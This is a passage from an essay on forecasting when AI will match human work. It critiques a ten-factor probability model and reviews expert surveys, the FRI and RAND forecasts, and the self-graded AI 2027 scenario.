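| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
| A pandemic doesn't stop it | 90% |
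| A depression doesn't stop it | 95% |

The ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%, even though seven of them are 60% or higher. Small disagreements about each step compound over ten steps. The geometric mean of the probabilities is 58%, and a reader who thinks it should be 80% gets a product of 11%, which is 27 times as high. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds".

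They name two mistakes that would make the result too low and argue that they avoided both. One is overlooking other routes to the goal, and they may have made that mistake in the second requirement. A machine that learns a skill more slowly than a person has to learn it only once, because its owner can copy what it learned to every other machine. Dropping that requirement raises the product to 1%.

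The other mistake is to estimate each step's probability from the world as it is now instead of assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. If someone had invented the algorithms and a fast way to train them, investors would pay for far more factories and power stations than they do today. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this, and that their figure for chip production would otherwise have been much lower. But such a world is hard to imagine, and a forecaster who pictures it a little too much like the present will underestimate the probability of several steps in a row.

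Their lowest probability depends on their assumption that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure, though they allowed for a wide margin of error. Even if the cost requirement were certain to be met, the product of the probabilities would be only 2.5%, so this estimate alone doesn't explain the low result.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their result was much lower than their intuition, and the judges of the contest they entered gave probabilities of roughly 10% to 45%. When multiplied probabilities and a direct judgement differ that much, at least one is wrong, and the multiplication can't show which. The method is better suited to a single job, such as autonomous gallbladder removal, which is a far less demanding target than automating nearly all valuable work by 2043. A single job has fewer requirements, and a forecaster can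 check some of them against a record.

### The record of AI forecasts

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third predicted it would arrive 15 to 25 years later, regardless of when the forecaster was writing. The predictions were much alike whether they came from experts or non-experts, and whether they had already failed or were still open. If the predicted date stays the same distance away for decades, the forecasts can't be based mainly on evidence about AI.

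Later surveys asked many researchers the same questions, which makes changes in the forecasts easier to see. Most of these surveys asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when they could do every occupation. The table gives the dates by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
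| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 2076 | not given |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2019 figure comes from *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a follow-up with people from the 2016 survey. Their predicted date for machines being able to do every task had moved 14 years later, although they expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016. In the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, the date was 13 years earlier than it had been just one year before.

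The wording of the question matters even more. An occupation is made up of tasks, yet in 2023 the forecast date for every occupation was 69 years later than the date for every task. Grace and colleagues asked some people to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, and their answers put it 17 years ahead. Others gave the chance for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years ahead. A forecaster who quotes one of these dates without its question can support very different views, depending on the date chosen.

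The 2016 survey also asked about particular jobs. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming surgeons by 2053. For AI researchers, the median estimate ranged from 80 years ahead (2096) among respondents who had studied in Europe to 124 years (2140) among those from North America. Respondents therefore expected their own job to last at least four decades longer than a surgeon's. In 2023, respondents still leaned this way. When asked to name an occupation that machines would automate last, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics.

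Neither job has been automated, so nobody can check the predicted dates yet, but the prediction that surgery would be automated before research looks doubtful. By late 2026, agents were completing nearly half of the two- to four-hour research tasks that OpenAI measured, while the FDA's records up to 2023 contained no surgical robot that made its own decisions during an operation. The researchers may have underestimated how much of their work a computer can check, or they may have known the difficulties of their own work better than those of surgery.

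The survey respondents' forecasts for mathematics already look too late. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top journals, and 27 to solve famous open problems. OpenAI's manuscripts and the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis came three years later, though mathematicians still have to judge both. The respondents also expected AI to need 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and the two agents' papers that experts rejected in 2026 are not evidence against that forecast.

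Other forecasts are too vague to score. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). The median respondent thought that machines could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and that the share would reach 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year date passed in 2023, but without an agreed way to measure the share, we can't tell whether the 40% forecast was right.

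The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI required AI to outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right about occupations if the parts of a job that AI can't yet do are the hard ones.

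*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report drafted largely by language models under researchers' direction. It finds that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. Sarma and colleagues consider this agreement a stronger signal than any one method gives. It would be stronger if the forecasters weren't all watching the same models improve. Sarma and colleagues also point out that nobody's accuracy can be judged from past AGI forecasts, because the field has no stock of settled ones. They advise planners to prepare for several possible futures instead of relying on one date.

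Detailed scenarios can be scored sooner, because they make claims about the next year or two. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described month by month how AI might automate AI research and surpass people by the end of 2027. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had been roughly two thirds as fast as predicted. This was a self-assessment, and it covered the easiest part to predict, since the first year mostly continued existing trends. The scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development.
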